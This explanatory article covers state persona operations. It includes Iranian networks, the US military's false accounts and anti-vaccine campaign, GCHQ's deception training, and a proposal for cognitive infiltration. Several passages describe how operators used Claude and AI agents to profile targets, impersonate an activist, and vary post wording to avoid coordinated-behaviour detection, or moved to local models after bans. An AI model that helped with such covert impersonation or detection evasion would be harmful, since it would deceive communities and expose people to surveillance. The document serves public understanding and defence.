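# State use of AI personas to infiltrate and manipulate online communities

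## What a state persona operation is, and what AI adds

In a state persona operation, a government or people working for it use false online identities to take part in a community whose members do not know who is behind the accounts. Governments and their contractors have run such accounts since at least 2010 to gather intelligence, spread messages, break up groups or draw people away from extremism. For most of that time, people wrote every message. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write and translate the messages and hold the conversations. AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them carry out a series of actions without a prompt for each one, can run the accounts.

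The biography on the X account @MariamJasmine_ began "Ex NHS Nurse" and expressed hope for a future with less inequality. It was one of a network of more than 80 accounts that posed as British people, 90% of them as women, and argued for Scottish independence. Linvill and Warren (2024) judged in *What's Hiding Under the Kilt?* that Iran's Revolutionary Guard, or someone acting for it, ran them all. From late 2021, the accounts posted about 250,000 messages and gained nearly 250,000 followers and over a million reposts. In early 2024, they produced at least 4% of the posts on X about Scottish independence.

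The nurse is a persona, an invented identity with a name, a history and a writing style, presented through one or more accounts. Such an account is called a sockpuppet because it poses as an independent person and hides who controls it. A persona is an AI persona if a language model wholly or mainly writes its messages, even if a person approves each one. The nurse was probably not an AI persona, since Linvill and Warren found signs of AI only in a handful of the network's profile pictures.

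Infiltration means joining a community under a false identity and taking part as a member, rather than broadcasting to it from outside. An influence operation is an organised effort to change what people believe or do while hiding its sponsor or its coordination. The Scottish network did both. A spy who joins a forum only to read is infiltrating without trying to influence anyone, while a fake news site tries to influence people without joining their community.

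Attribution is a judgement about who is behind an operation, made with a stated degree of confidence. It usually relies on a chain of links. Microsoft had named several fake news sites as Iranian, and another site, notourwar.com, shared an internet address with them. On 16 November 2023 that site published an apparently invented story about American officers in Crete who had turned against Israel's war in Gaza. Three days later the fake British personas began promoting the story with hashtags that nobody else used. The next day, the same text appeared word for word on IUVM Press, an outlet associated with domains that the US Justice Department had seized as tools of the Revolutionary Guard. Linvill and Warren also traced an odd slogan, "Olympics with the taste of blood", from an IUVM page to the network. Coincidence is a poor explanation for either link. But both lead to IUVM, so the attribution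 is only as sound as the Justice Department's, and it doesn't establish whether Guard officers or people hired for the work ran the accounts.

That last distinction affects who can be held responsible for an operation. A state body is part of the government, and its staff act on orders. A contractor is a private firm or person that the government pays and can disown. A state-aligned group promotes the state's aims, perhaps with its money or encouragement, but nobody has shown that it takes orders. Investigators use these labels loosely. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a set of case studies from the company that makes Claude, applies "state-aligned" to three Iranian operations, but one was tied to an organisation under Iran's Ministry of Culture and would be a state body by the definition here. Confidence in attributions also varies. Anthropic has high confidence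 that officials of the United Arab Emirates were behind a network of about 300 accounts. It has low confidence that the operator who sought informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than one of its officers.

### Four purposes

States use personas to collect intelligence, change opinion and disrupt groups, among other purposes. Collecting intelligence means reading what members write when they think no outsider is present, and finding out who they are. In a brochure that journalists found among leaked Colombian military files, the surveillance vendor S2T offered fake accounts that would enter private WhatsApp and Telegram groups and harvest the member lists. The Scottish network mainly tried to change opinion. Disrupting a group means making it work less well, for instance by discrediting its leading members or flooding a platform with complaints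 against them. One China-based operator in Anthropic's case studies planned to do both to Uyghur journalists in exile.

The remaining purpose is steering individuals, one at a time, towards a decision such as informing on a group or leaving it. This includes counter-radicalization (measures to stop people adopting or acting on violent extremist beliefs) when officials do it through personas. Recruiters of informants and counter-radicalization officers have very different aims but use much the same methods online. They find someone with doubts, learn what troubles them, win their trust and suggest a next step.

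One account can serve several purposes because they all depend on the trust of other members. The clearest example comes from an Iranian exile movement, not a state. People whom Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin had an AI agent read about 8,400 posts by a real activist, then write to the activist's contacts in that person's name. Strictly, this is impersonation rather than an invented persona. The agent held political conversations with the contacts, and the operators used roughly 51,944 archived messages from those conversations to compile psychological dossiers on dozens of people inside Iran. They also used the impersonation accounts to send a fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

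Purposes can also change over time, so the reason a state gives for creating an account is a poor guide to what the account will do later. *From Texas to Tehran* (Murray and Linvill, 2026) describes a later network linked to the Revolutionary Guard, with personas in Texas, California, Latin America and the British Isles. These accounts built followings by posting about local disputes such as immigration and Scottish independence. After the strikes on Iran of 28 February 2026, they switched to defending the Iranian government, as PolitiFact reported.

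### The parts of an operation

Operators first have to invent a community member. Those behind the Scottish network wrote individual biographies, with details as specific as a favourite Liverpool defender, and found photographs, nearly all of them stolen from real people. Darren Linvill told PolitiFact that Iranian campaigns of this type create accounts "by hand". A language model can write biographies and distinct voices in bulk, and an image generator can produce the faces. An operator whom Anthropic connected to S2T had Claude write posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for personas on both sides of Iranian politics, and was building more than 255 synthetic accounts.

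A member with no past looks odd, so the account also needs a history. Operators used to let new accounts age or buy old ones. Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025) describes a network that promoted regime change in Iran. Its first 37 known accounts were all created in 2023, and almost all posted nothing until January 2025. Buying old accounts is quicker. In a collection of essays by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022), Jacob Wallis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute recalls Twitter accounts that had advertised Indonesian IT support or adult entertainment and then switched together to posting in Chinese about the Hong Kong protests. Wallis's team suspected that a proxy for the Chinese government had bought them. Software can now fill the waiting period with plausible activity, as an Istanbul company's platform did for about a thousand accounts aimed at Malaysia. But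 it cannot backdate an account's creation, so AI probably saves less time on this step than on any other.

Getting to know the community was traditionally the hard part. An outsider had to learn its grudges, jokes and dialect, or an agency had to hire someone who already knew them. The operator in the Syrian case did not know Arabic. Claude sorted messages from over 100 WhatsApp groups into profiles of people who might be open to an approach, and checked the dialect and military vocabulary in the operator's own messages.

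Claude also handled much of the conversation, drafting the approaches and translating the replies. Before language models, each conversation required a person who was fluent in the language and could remember what the persona had said last month, so one officer could keep up only a limited number of friendships. A model can keep many going at once and consult the full history of each, though the developer's safeguards may limit this. Claude declined this operator's requests for covert interrogation and for personas on a large scale.

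Accounts that support one another look like a crowd. Platforms use the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are. People used to coordinate these accounts with shared scripts and shifts, which left visible patterns. The accounts in the network Citizen Lab identified posted during the same hours and used identical strings of hashtags. A model can word the same message differently for every account. An operator in Kenya had Claude turn talking points into batches of exactly 50 posts that would pass for spontaneous comment. Agents can also draw on shared instruction files, and Anthropic observed that the people producing the content then need not know each other. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) predict in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that swarms of agents will infiltrate communities and coordinate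 without a central script.

Operators also have to report to the superiors who fund them, and AI can help write those reports. In October 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts connected to a sham research centre in Latin America. The accounts mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them making campaign content with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The centre itself used an older method: a fabricated identity appears to have controlled it, and the local employees did their research in good faith without knowing they were working for Russians, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Internal reports are valuable evidence of intent but weaker evidence of results,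 because the people who write them have an incentive to exaggerate.

### Three degrees of automation

At the lowest degree of automation, the model drafts posts and a person publishes them. The Kenyan operator worked this way, taking finished posts from a panel that Claude had laid out for copying.

At the middle degree, the model holds the conversations while a person supervises, choosing whom it talks to and stepping in when something goes wrong. The account impersonating the activist came close to this. Its operators gave the agent an identity and targets, and a committee in the wider operation approved material, but the agent itself wrote to the contacts.

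At the highest degree of automation, AI agents run the accounts while people set the aims. The New York Times reported in September 2026 that groups in China, Iran and Israel had used open-source AI to put thousands of autonomous bots on social media, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*. Such operations favour open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on private hardware, where the developer can't see or stop their use.

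The degrees describe who handles the account, not the volume of output. One person in Bangladesh wrote a program that had Claude invent news in fixed batches of 15 headlines and three full stories, while a second script queued videos on YouTube months ahead. This took very little supervision, but the programs only broadcast content and never had to talk to anyone. More automation also doesn't mean more harm. Anthropic noted, in writing about hacking, that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins. The same should hold for personas, since a single closely supervised conversation that produces an informant may matter more than a thousand bots.

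### The Breakout Scale

Investigators commonly measure an operation's reach with the Breakout Scale, whose six categories are modelled on those for tropical storms. Its inventor, the investigator Ben Nimmo, explains it in the collection by Jackson and colleagues. He starts by asking how many communities see the operation's content, and on how many platforms.

| Category | What has happened | Nimmo's example |
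|---|---|---|
| One | The content stays in one community on one platform | Twitter bots that retweet only each other |
| Two | The content is on several platforms but stays in its original community, or reaches several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that put forged documents on over 300 platforms and forums, mostly to no response |
| Three | Several communities on each of several platforms share the content | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network, once influencers in four places picked up its posts in late 2020 |
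| Four | Mainstream media report the content uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Russian trolls |
| Five | A celebrity or politician amplifies it | Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, unveiling documents that Secondary Infektion had leaked |
| Six | It causes, or credibly threatens, a direct effect on events, policy or diplomacy | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event run by Indian Chronicles, a fifteen-year influence operation |

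A rating best describes an operation at one point in time. Secondary Infektion spent nearly all its life in Category Two but reached Category Five once. The scale measures exposure, which is necessary for persuasion but doesn't prove it. Whether these campaigns shift public opinion is still in question, as DiResta (2026) notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*. Analysts also apply the scale inconsistently. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three despite finding no evidence that its videos reached anyone beyond the accounts that carried them, which seems closer to Nimmo's Category Two.

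The scale is a poor fit for infiltration. Anthropic rated the Mojahedin operation Category Two, which is fair as a measure of reach, but there are now dossiers on dozens of people in Iran because they trusted a friend's account. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues more generally that the scale suits operations that need to go viral and misses those that work through relationships and a place in the community. A persona meant to collect intelligence may rate only Category One even when it succeeds.

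### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what outsiders know about these operations comes from leaks, procurement papers, platform takedowns, AI companies' logs and court files. Leaks are often the only inside view, but someone chose what to leak, and some of the best-known documents are sales material. S2T's brochure, for example, is evidence of what the company offered. Anthropic saw the operator it observed doing similar preparatory work but could not confirm that anyone had carried out the later stages.

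Procurement papers have a similar gap. A tender shows what an agency wanted and a contract shows what it bought, but neither shows what its officers then did. Only some governments publish these papers, so the more open ones are easier to document.

Platform takedowns supply the largest datasets. They include only networks that a platform noticed and chose to disclose, so they probably overrepresent clumsy ones. The data on a disclosed network can also be incomplete. In June 2020 Twitter released 23,750 accounts that it linked to the Chinese government but withheld another 150,000 hacked or stolen accounts because they had belonged to real users.

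AI companies' logs are a newer source and cover a different stage of an operation. Anthropic can see operators planning a campaign before any account has posted, but it loses sight of the campaign once it goes live. It sees only the use of its own models, and it published the cases it found most notable and novel, so they are not a representative sample of ordinary practice. Banning a user may not stop the activity. After Anthropic cut off the developer of a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, the system kept running on local models.

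Court files link evidence to named defendants, who can in principle contest it. But prosecutors choose the cases, and they have little reason to charge their own country's intelligence officers. Researchers can also overlook their own country's operations. In the collection by Jackson and colleagues, Eneken Tikk and Mika Kerttunen warn against assuming that only adversaries run influence operations.

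All five sources miss the operations that succeed in staying secret. Anthropic found that most of the influence content it discovered drew little or no genuine engagement, but that finding covers only operations that were caught. An officer who has used a persona to read a forum for six years without arousing suspicion would not appear in any of these sources, and no one outside the intelligence service can say how many such officers there are.

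## American military and British intelligence accounts since 2010

On 22 June 2010, a US Air Force contracting office at MacDill Air Force Base in Tampa, Florida, posted a public notice asking which companies could supply persona-management software. Such software lets one person run several false identities without mixing them up. The notice, *Online Persona Management Service* (2010), called for 50 user licences with 10 personas per user, or 500 in total. The office was buying for US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and it listed MacDill, Kabul and Baghdad as the places of work.

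### Persona-management software

Each persona needed a background, history and supporting details that fitted its supposed culture and home. One operator would switch between all ten personas at a single workstation, and the software would disguise the operator's location. The Washington Times (2011) explained that the software would also display the time, weather and news in the persona's supposed home, to prevent mistakes such as saying good morning when it was night there.

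The contract went to Ntrepid, a little-known Californian company. Commander Bill Speaks, a Centcom spokesman, confirmed the winner and the price of $2.76 million to Raw Story (2011). The Air Force probably signed the contract before the end of September 2010, although accounts usually date it to 2011, when the press found out about it. *Persona Management Software* (Swartz, 2011), a request for government records by the programmer and activist Aaron Swartz, quoted the contract number, which has a "10" where federal contract numbers carry the fiscal year.

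Raw Story found it odd that Ntrepid did not appear on the government's list of interested vendors. Speaks replied that companies did not have to add themselves to the list to compete. The notice named a product of the privacy firm Anonymizer "or equal" for five of the six items, and Ntrepid's chief technology officer had founded Anonymizer. The Air Force seems to have described what this supplier already sold, which may explain why it chose Ntrepid.

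HBGary Federal, a security contractor, was one company that did put itself on the list. The contract came to light in early 2011, when hackers from the protest group Anonymous published the company's internal emails. The extracts in Boing Boing's *HBGary's high-volume astroturfing technology and the Feds who requested it* (2011) describe a separate, ready-made workspace for each persona, with visual reminders of whom the operator was playing. Software would keep the accounts supplied with plausible posts. One passage proposed making a persona appear to have attended a real conference, so that it could then introduce itself to important people there. HBGary Federal did not get the work, and Ntrepid may have delivered something quite different. But the emails do show that in 2010 a contractor thought the hard part was keeping an operator from confusing several personas.

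Speaks told the Guardian (republished in Common Dreams, 2011) that the technology supported classified blogging on foreign-language websites, in languages including Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and Pashto, to counter extremist and enemy propaganda. Speaks said Centcom did not use it in English because addressing Americans with it would be unlawful. The Guardian believed the contract was part of Operation Earnest Voice, a psychological-warfare programme that was first aimed at al-Qaida's online supporters in Iraq and had reportedly grown to $200 million. General James Mattis, then head of Centcom, told a Senate committee that the programme was meant to disrupt the recruitment and training of suicide bombers.

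Centcom's purchase of Ntrepid's software is better established than its use. Centcom would not tell the Guardian whether the project was in operation. The Washington Times, citing documents and US officials, reported that troops used the false identities to infiltrate extremist groups and, in some cases, to spread disinformation among al-Qaida and the Taliban to disrupt their operations. But the newspaper did not name any persona, forum or result, so the claim rests only on the sources it cited.

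After the Guardian's story appeared, Centcom's Speaks also told Boing Boing (*US military launches Operation Sock Puppet*, 2011) that the military would not use the software on US-based websites, including Facebook and Twitter. Before the decade ended, people associated with the US military were running false accounts on both. Those accounts may have used different software, so the promise wasn't necessarily broken, but it was a poor guide to what the military would do.

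### The accounts in "Unheard Voice"

In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, removed two overlapping sets of accounts. They gave part of the data to Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group. In *Unheard Voice* (2022), Graphika and the Observatory said they believed the activity was the most extensive covert pro-Western operation that independent researchers had examined. Twitter's data included 299,566 tweets by 146 accounts, the earliest from March 2012. Meta's included 39 Facebook profiles, 16 pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts, active between 2017 and July 2022.

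Some of the Twitter accounts were overt and had links to the Trans-Regional Web Initiative, a programme of foreign-language news sites that acknowledged American military sponsorship. The researchers used profiles, posts and account data to separate these from the covert accounts, and studied only the covert ones.

To identify the audience, they then found 60,798 active Twitter accounts that followed at least one covert account, kept the 13,946 with the densest connections to one another, and sorted these into 49 communities. Iranian communities made up 45% of the map, with supporters and opponents of the government in almost equal numbers. Arabic-speaking communities, mostly Iraqi, made up 21% and Afghan ones 11%. About a fifth of the covert Twitter accounts had no followers on the map. The researchers used the map and the content of the posts to identify four campaigns, aimed at Iran, Afghanistan,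 Central Asia and the Arabic-speaking Middle East. The network's investigators wrote in Lawfare that it had emerged as early as 2017 but was busiest in its last three years.

The Central Asian campaign centred on ten sham news outlets. Its personas claimed to live in Europe and Central Asia, appeared as the outlets' administrators and posted their articles in existing groups on the Russian network Odnoklassniki, including one called Fighters of Kyrgyzstan. The infiltration was limited, since the personas joined communities mainly to post links. The articles praised American aid and warned of Russian "imperialism". Some were word-for-word Russian translations of US embassy press releases.

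The Iranian personas were often women and claimed professions such as teacher or political analyst. Most of the content was what one would expect from an American operation, but some Twitter accounts promoted Iranian hardliners, possibly to win followers among the government's supporters. The operators used image generators to make faces for some personas across the network. The researchers did not report that a language model wrote any of the posts, so these were not AI personas as defined earlier.

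The posts drew little response. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19% of the covert accounts and pages had more than 1,000 followers. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared their connection to the US military. But two videos from the Central Asian outlets each drew hundreds of thousands of views on Facebook. One concerned Kyrgyzstan's reported ban on Russian war symbols, and the other, which had no political message, showed an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert.

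Few people in Central Asia use Twitter, so the low engagement there partly reflects a badly chosen platform. Likes and retweets also don't measure any intelligence that the personas may have collected. But the campaigns look like failures as attempts to change public opinion. They came closest to a wider audience with a petition that the covert accounts promoted. Four articles on the Kazakh site of Radio Liberty, which the US government funds, linked to it, but the researchers could not tell whether the operators had created the petition.

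Twitter listed the United States and Great Britain as the network's "presumptive countries of origin" without publishing its reasons, while Meta at first listed only the United States. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory named no organisation. In November 2022, Meta's *Third Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* linked the network to "individuals associated with the US military". That wording does not establish whether a commander had approved the work. According to Meta, the network's targets were in twelve countries, including Algeria, Somalia, Kazakhstan and Russia.

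At least one platform knowingly allowed accounts of this kind. The Intercept (2023) cited its earlier report that US Special Operations Command had persuaded Twitter to permit a network of sham accounts, against the company's rules. The accounts claimed, among other things, that the Iranian government was stealing the organs of Afghan civilians. A platform may therefore have known about such accounts and tolerated them before it took them down.

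The exposure had an effect inside the Pentagon. DiResta (2026), who co-authored "Unheard Voice", recalls in *Fewer Bots, More Ads* that a month after the report appeared, the Washington Post reported that Colin Kahl, the department's head of policy, had ordered the military commands to review their online influence work. Officials worried that fake personas could damage American credibility even when the personas told the truth.

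### The campaign against Chinese vaccines

In June 2024, the Reuters special report *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* revealed that from spring 2020 to mid-2021 the US military had used false accounts to turn people in developing countries against Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines. Some of the personas' posts were untrue. Reporters interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, contractors and researchers, and examined the accounts.

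In the Philippines, Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) that matched descriptions from former military officials. The operators posed as Filipinos, created almost all of the accounts in the summer of 2020, and built the campaign around a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". Matching accounts to a description is weaker evidence than tracing them technically, but X then checked its own data and removed the accounts as a coordinated campaign. A senior Defense Department official also acknowledged that the military had secretly disparaged China's vaccine in the developing world, an admission of a kind that few attributions of persona operations have.

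The campaign's main advocate was General Jonathan Braga, who commanded American special operations forces in the Pacific. China was offering vaccines to the Philippines while the United States was putting its own population first. Chinese officials had also claimed, without evidence, that an American service member might have brought the virus to Wuhan. "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud," one senior officer involved told Reuters. Soldiers and contractors carried out the campaign at MacDill, the base where the military had sought persona-management software ten years earlier.

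Centcom ran its own version in Central Asia and the Middle East, using false accounts to tell Muslims that the Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin and that Islamic law therefore forbade them. Sinovac, the maker of the main Chinese vaccine in the Philippines, said its product contained nothing from pigs, and many religious authorities held that a life-saving vaccine would be permissible even if it did. An internal X document that Reuters reviewed traced more than 150 false accounts to Centcom and its contractors in Tampa. The earlier study "Unheard Voice" had flagged some of the accounts involved in the Pentagon's operations but did not link them to a particular command, which the X document helps to do.

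At least six senior State Department officials responsible for the region objected to the campaign from the beginning, arguing that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear. The Pentagon had previously needed embassy approval for peacetime psychological operations, but in 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper signed a secret order that let commanders bypass the diplomats when the adversary was China or Russia.

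Facebook executives also objected, telling the Pentagon in the summer of 2020 that their staff had easily identified the false accounts, which broke the company's rules on fake identities and Covid misinformation. The military replied that many of the accounts served counterterrorism, asked Facebook to leave them up, and promised to stop the Covid material. Some of the accounts stayed up and the anti-vaccine campaign continued, in effect protected by the accounts' counterterrorism purpose.

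Facebook then raised the matter with the new Biden administration's National Security Council. By the spring of 2021, the council had ordered the military to stop all anti-vaccine messages. Reuters found that such posts continued through April and other deceptive Covid messages continued into the summer, but it could not determine why the order had not stopped them immediately.

The Pentagon responded publicly that the military uses social media, among other means, to counter "malign influence attacks" on the United States and its allies, and that China had started a disinformation campaign of its own. According to the senior defence official, however, an internal review had also found social and political messages "many, many leagues away" from any acceptable military objective. The Pentagon withdrew parts of Esper's order, required commanders to work closely with American diplomats in the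 countries concerned, and restricted operations aimed at whole populations.

The Pentagon's audit also found that military leaders had not kept enough control over their contractors. According to Reuters' source, the audit criticised General Dynamics IT, the main contractor, for doing too little to hide where the accounts came from. In February 2024 the company won a $493 million contract to continue providing clandestine influence services.

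Reuters could not determine how many people saw the campaign's posts or whether the posts caused any deaths. The false accounts had tens of thousands of followers between them. In June 2021, only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, against a government target of 70 million, and almost 24,000 had died of Covid. President Rodrigo Duterte was threatening to jail people who refused the vaccine. Filipinos also had other reasons to be reluctant. A troubled dengue vaccine had made many of them wary since 2016, and disputes in the South China Sea had made them suspicious of China. Esperanza Cabral, a former health secretary, was sure that many people had died of Covid unnecessarily, but she was referring to vaccine refusal in general, so her judgement does not show how much of it the accounts caused.

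The campaign's harm may have been small, but nobody involved had grounds to assume it would be. Doubt about one vaccine often spreads to others, and public health experts told Reuters that the campaign could have undermined the American vaccines that arrived later. A government that lies about medicine through false identities also risks a backlash against other health programmes if it is exposed, even if almost no one read the lies. The CIA once used a sham hepatitis vaccination programme in Pakistan as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. When this became public, there was a backlash against an unrelated polio campaign and people attacked health workers.

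### Bought audiences and requests for AI-generated users

The network that DiResta examined in 2026 seems not to use sockpuppets, at least to spread its content. It consists of seven news sites in languages including Arabic, Farsi, Russian and Spanish. General Dynamics IT is running Google advertisements for all seven, as well as for a publication that openly belongs to Centcom. Posts by the sites' main X accounts drew more than 67 million views. Entorno Diario, a site for Latin America, accounted for over 56 million of them with 227 posts, while its English-language counterpart drew 2,426 views with 135 posts. DiResta infers that someone paid for the Spanish audience, but X has no comprehensive archive of advertisements that could confirm this.

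Readers still have little help in identifying who is behind the articles. The first two sites discovered describe themselves as products of a media organisation funded by the US government, without mentioning the military. DiResta could not verify 31 of the 55 bylines across the network, though some may belong to real people who need a pseudonym for their safety. The advertising link also does not show who at the Pentagon commissions or approves the articles.

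If advertising is the Pentagon's new method, its appeal is that it reached far more people than the accounts described in "Unheard Voice" did. But an advertisement can't join a closed group or ask a member a question, so the military could give up sockpuppets for mass messaging and still want them for collecting intelligence.

A 2024 procurement document suggests that the American military wants AI personas. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Wants to Use AI to Create Deepfake Internet Users* (2024) describes the document, a 76-page list of technologies sought by Joint Special Operations Command, which handles the country's most secret military missions. The list includes technology to generate "convincing online personas" for social media and other sites. Each persona should look like a unique person who does not exist, with several facial expressions and photographs good enough for an identity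 document. The command also wanted "selfie" videos, with sound and matching artificial backgrounds, that the platforms' algorithms would not detect. Special operations troops would use this technology "to gather information from public online forums".

This stated purpose differs from that of a request made the year before. In 2023 the parent body, Special Operations Command, expressed interest in using deepfakes (synthetic video or audio that passes for a real recording) for influence operations and disinformation campaigns.

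The 2024 specifications cover how a persona looks and sounds. None of the requirements that The Intercept quoted is for software that would write the persona's messages or hold its conversations. A human officer could still write every message, as Ntrepid's customers would have done, and the result would not be an AI persona. Centcom's contractors had already given some of their false accounts AI-generated faces by 2022, and the request would improve that part of their work.

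The Air Force's 2010 notice led to a purchase within months. The 2024 list is only a request, and The Intercept did not report that any company had built the technology or that any officer had used it. The request for still photographs could easily lead to use, because the earlier accounts show that people working for the Pentagon were willing to use artificial faces. The precedent for video is weaker. DiResta notes that at least one of the newer Pentagon-linked news sites had an AI-generated newscaster present its stories on Instagram, but that is very different from faking a private person's selfie video.

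The request is in tension with American warnings about the same technology. In September 2023 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency had jointly described synthetic media as a growing challenge. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that the technology had no legitimate use besides deception and that American adoption would embolden other militaries. Daniel Byman, a security scholar at Georgetown University, pointed to a conflict within the government, where some branches are tasked with deception while much of the rest depends on the public believing what it says.

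### Britain's Joint Threat Research Intelligence Group

The American evidence consists largely of purchases and of accounts that platforms caught, while the British evidence consists of instructions to staff. In 2014 NBC News and The Intercept published classified presentations by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, had leaked them. The presentations are about a previously secret unit, the Joint Threat Research Intelligence Group (JTRIG).

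GCHQ's JTRIG unit described its work to fellow intelligence officers at a conference in 2012. The slides, *Cyber Integration* (GCHQ, 2014), list core functions that include covert internet investigations, "active covert internet operations", and providing internet access that nobody could trace to the agency. The covert operations cover both "effects" and online human intelligence, meaning information gained by dealing with people. Elsewhere in the leaked material, GCHQ summed up JTRIG's purpose as "using online techniques to make something happen in the real or cyber world", which it said included influence and disruption (The Intercept, 2014).

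GCHQ's *The Art of Deception* (2014), a 52-page training presentation produced in 2012, gives the clearest account of how officers were supposed to influence events. It divides the work into online human intelligence, strategic influence, and disruption, which includes attacks on computer networks. The training draws on psychology, sociology, anthropology and magic, and its headings include trust, obedience, compliance and elicitation (getting people to reveal things without realising it). GCHQ had a "Human Science Operations Cell" for this work, whose staff studied how people follow leaders and come to trust one another online.

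GCHQ listed several techniques for discrediting a target. An officer could publish a blog post in the name of someone who claimed to be the target's victim, post damaging information on forums, or write to the target's family and friends. In a false-flag operation, the officer would publish material and make it look like someone else's work. A honey trap would use sex to lure the target into a compromising situation. GCHQ had a separate list of techniques for damaging companies.

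The invented victim is a particularly harmful kind of persona. Most of the American personas needed an audience of thousands to have any effect, but an invented victim might need to convince only an employer or a spouse, and would not show up in a study of likes and retweets.

GCHQ's targets for these methods went beyond hostile states and terrorists and included Anonymous, the movement that had published HBGary Federal's emails. According to NBC reporting recounted by The Intercept, GCHQ disrupted Anonymous with denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer with traffic until it stops responding. Anonymous used such attacks itself. The slides also discuss using online deception instead of ordinary law enforcement against people suspected of crimes, and one title page describes the work as "pushing the boundaries". Gabriella Coleman, a scholar of Anonymous at McGill University, objected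 that targeting hacktivists, people who use online disruption as political protest, amounts to targeting citizens for their political beliefs. Her objection applies better to people who merely sympathised with Anonymous than to those who attacked websites. But an officer could use a false blog post against someone without establishing which group they belonged to, even though a court would have to establish that before punishing them.

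The Intercept asked GCHQ whether it conducted false-flag operations, whether it tried to manipulate political discussion online, and whether its mandate extended to common criminals. GCHQ answered none of these questions. It said that it does not comment on intelligence matters and that all its work follows a strict legal and policy framework that ensures its activities are "authorised, necessary and proportionate". It named its overseers as the Secretary of State, two independent commissioners and a parliamentary committee.

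Glenn Greenwald concluded in his Intercept article that the documents leave no doubt that agencies infiltrate online communities and run false-flag operations to discredit people. The documents do prove that GCHQ had a unit whose assigned work included covert influence and disruption, that it taught its officers to deceive people online, and that it shared the material with the intelligence services of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Such a programme takes money and approval, so the techniques were not just one officer's suggestions.

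The slides are much weaker evidence of what JTRIG did day to day. A training presentation shows what trainees may be asked to do, and officers presenting to allied agencies have a reason to make their unit sound capable. Apart from the action against Anonymous, the material published in 2014 shows little about how often officers used a technique, against whom, or whether it worked. Researchers have no British counterpart to the 299,566 tweets they could read.

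GCHQ's reply does not show whether the agency used the techniques in the presentation. It said only that its work was authorised and lawful, and it could have said this even if it had used all of them. Checking that claim would require the authorisations for particular operations, including the target's name and the reason for choosing deception over arrest. A training presentation would not contain those records.

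## The proposal to infiltrate extremist and conspiracy communities

*Conspiracy Theories* (Sunstein and Vermeule, 2009) proposed that government agents enter the groups that produce conspiracy theories and argue with the people in them. The two Harvard law professors wanted to plant doubts in a group rather than discredit its members, a milder kind of infiltration than the deception GCHQ secretly taught its officers a few years later. Cass Sunstein then ran the White House office that oversees policy on information quality, so critics read the article as a possible plan and not just an academic exercise.

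### Crippled epistemology

Sunstein and Vermeule define a conspiracy theory as an explanation of events that points to powerful people who try to conceal their role. They acknowledge that some such theories are true, including those about the Watergate bugging and the CIA's experiments with LSD. Their proposal concerns only theories that are false, harmful and unjustified given the information available in the wider society. Their main example is the belief that American officials carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001 or let them happen. In a 2006 poll, about 36% of respondents agreed with a statement to that effect.

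Sunstein and Vermeule think that most people who believe conspiracy theories have a "crippled epistemology", a phrase they take from the political theorist Russell Hardin. People learn nearly everything they know from others, so someone with only a few sources, most of them wrong, can reason sensibly and still reach an absurd conclusion. Mental illness is a poor explanation because there are so many believers.

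Several processes limit those sources. Suppose the first person to speak in a group blames a disaster on a conspiracy, and a second person with no firm view agrees. A third, who has some evidence against the idea, may assume the other two know more and go along with them. Other members keep quiet about their doubts to stay on good terms with the group. People who talk mainly to those who agree with them also tend to develop more extreme views. Eventually the doubters leave, and those who stay hear even less disagreement.

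Such a group is difficult to correct from outside because believers treat a denial by the alleged conspirators as more evidence of the conspiracy. Sunstein and Vermeule call this the "self-sealing quality" of conspiracy theories. Some people who came to accept that a hijacked plane had hit the Pentagon on September 11 decided that the government must have invented the theory that no plane hit it to make other sceptics look foolish. Independent experts face the same problem. When the magazine *Popular Mechanics* rebutted theories about the attacks, believers claimed that one of its reporters was a cousin of the Secretary of Homeland Security and was spreading disinformation for him.

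Officials therefore tend to give up on committed believers and address the general public. Sunstein and Vermeule object that a public rebuttal may make a theory more plausible by suggesting that many people already believe it. They also warn that the committed believers may be the most dangerous. The men behind the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing shared a set of conspiracy beliefs about the federal government with many people who never acted on them.

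Sunstein and Vermeule list five ways a government could respond to conspiracy theories. It could ban them, tax the people who spread them, argue against the theories itself, hire credible private parties to do so, or informally encourage such parties to help. They write that each "will have a place under imaginable conditions", which alarmed some readers because the list includes a ban. But the policy they recommend, "cognitive infiltration", combines only the last three. Government agents or their allies would enter chat rooms, social networks or in-person meetings and question a theory's facts, its logic or what it implies people should do.

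### Open and anonymous participation

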